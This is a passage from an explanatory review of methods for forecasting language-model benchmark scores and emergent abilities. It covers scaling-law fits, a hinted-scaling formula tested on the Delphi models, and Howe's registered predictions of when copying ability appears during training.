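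The 39% figure is the share of tasks that fit one type of curve, not the share of forecasts that came true. A different formula might predict some of the jumps, and a close fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast. For example, in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), a formula based on parameters and training tokens fitted the GSM8K results of the models as a group better than one based on compute alone, but its error for the largest model was still comparatively large.

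The same task can also look regular in one study and irregular in another. Lourie and colleagues found that scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as model design and the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training datasets came out ahead.

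Poorly tuned small models may account for some of the irregularity. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Trying only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size revealed no reliable trend, even in pretraining loss. A trend was visible with 64 combinations, and with 256 it predicted larger models accurately. Forecasts of task scores depend on the same small models, so they have these errors as well as errors of their own.

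Other recent results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a formula with two constants describes accuracy well for models with up to 17 billion parameters, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. But the approach covers only models that already score above chance. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used compute to predict the loss on each task's answers, then used that loss to predict accuracy. For a model left out of the fit, it forecast a combined score of 0.3837 on a collection of tasks, and the model scored 0.3865.

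Forecasts can also start partway through training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a neural network to predict the rest of a model's accuracy curve from the early part of its training run. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, 44% lower than that of a widely used formula. This could help a developer decide whether to continue a run already under way.

### Using hints to raise scores above zero

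The longest successful extrapolation on tasks where small models barely score comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They gave models varying amounts of help, measured how accuracy rose with both help and scale, and used the pattern to predict accuracy without help. Methods based on repeated sampling and fine-tuning also measure weak models under easier conditions to predict how stronger ones will do under normal conditions.

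They tried three kinds of hint. One showed the model the first part of a worked solution, and another showed the whole solution with some of the words hidden. For the third, they added the token scores of a stronger model that could see the solution to the weaker model's own scores before choosing each token. They then fitted a single formula to all the results for a given kind of hint:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

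C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A and L are the curve's upper and lower limits, F is a minimum score, and the β terms are constants. The formula adds compute and help inside the curve, so one can substitute for the other. If β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 5, raising H by 0.4 has the same effect as multiplying compute by ten. Setting H to 0 gives the forecast for the original test.

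The main test used Delphi, a series of open models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. On GSM8K without hints, every model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the largest scored 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues used the third kind of hint on models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs and predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low.

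Across several model families and tests, the median forecast error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without them. The difference was largest when the forecast without hints was based on very little information. In one case, that forecast used two small Qwen2.5 models to predict that another model would score close to 100% on AIME competition problems, but the model scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

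Random variation between training runs greatly affected prediction accuracy. On Delphi, the average error over different starting points was 10.2 points when van Adrichem and colleagues used one seed at each compute level, but 3.3 when they averaged several. Extending a curve to a thousand times the compute magnifies small differences between weak models.

These forecasts were also made after the large models had been trained. The main comparison left out families in which every model scored zero, so it can't show how often the method would predict a rise that doesn't happen. The method also requires a correct worked solution to every problem, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved.

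### Forecasts registered in advance

According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, Delphi's developers registered a forecast of their largest model's final loss and predicted it to within 0.2% from models with a three-hundredth of its compute. To forecast benchmark scores, they predicted loss from compute, then accuracy from loss. Their small models scored too close to chance to show how accuracy depends on loss, so they estimated that relationship from other developers' models.

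Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, registered forecasts of when a simple copying ability would appear during a training run. A model with this ability recognises a sequence from earlier in the text and continues it the same way. Before a small model can do this, one of its attention heads learns to attend to the previous token. In 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seed, this head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training run. Runs in which the head formed earlier also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A fall in the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but came only 50 steps before the ability.

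Howe then fixed a rule that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the head formed, and tested it on new runs. The rule was right in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. It raised no false alarms in six runs where the training data made copying impossible to learn.

Two further experiments exposed weaknesses in the rule. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the head formed and caused a false alarm in all ten runs where the model couldn't learn to copy. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early improvement in copying. In the other experiment, halving either the learning rate or the amount of data per step more than doubled the wait between the warning sign and the ability. Howe therefore replaced the fixed wait with a ratio, predicting that the ability would appear about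 1.19 times as far into training as the warning sign. The new rule was right in all five runs of another registered test.

This is stronger evidence of prediction than a curve fitted to known results, partly because Howe also reports the registered predictions that failed. But the method forecasts when a model will learn something during training, not how large a model must be to learn it. It also depends on knowing which internal change comes first, and Howe knew this for copying because earlier researchers had worked out how small models copy.
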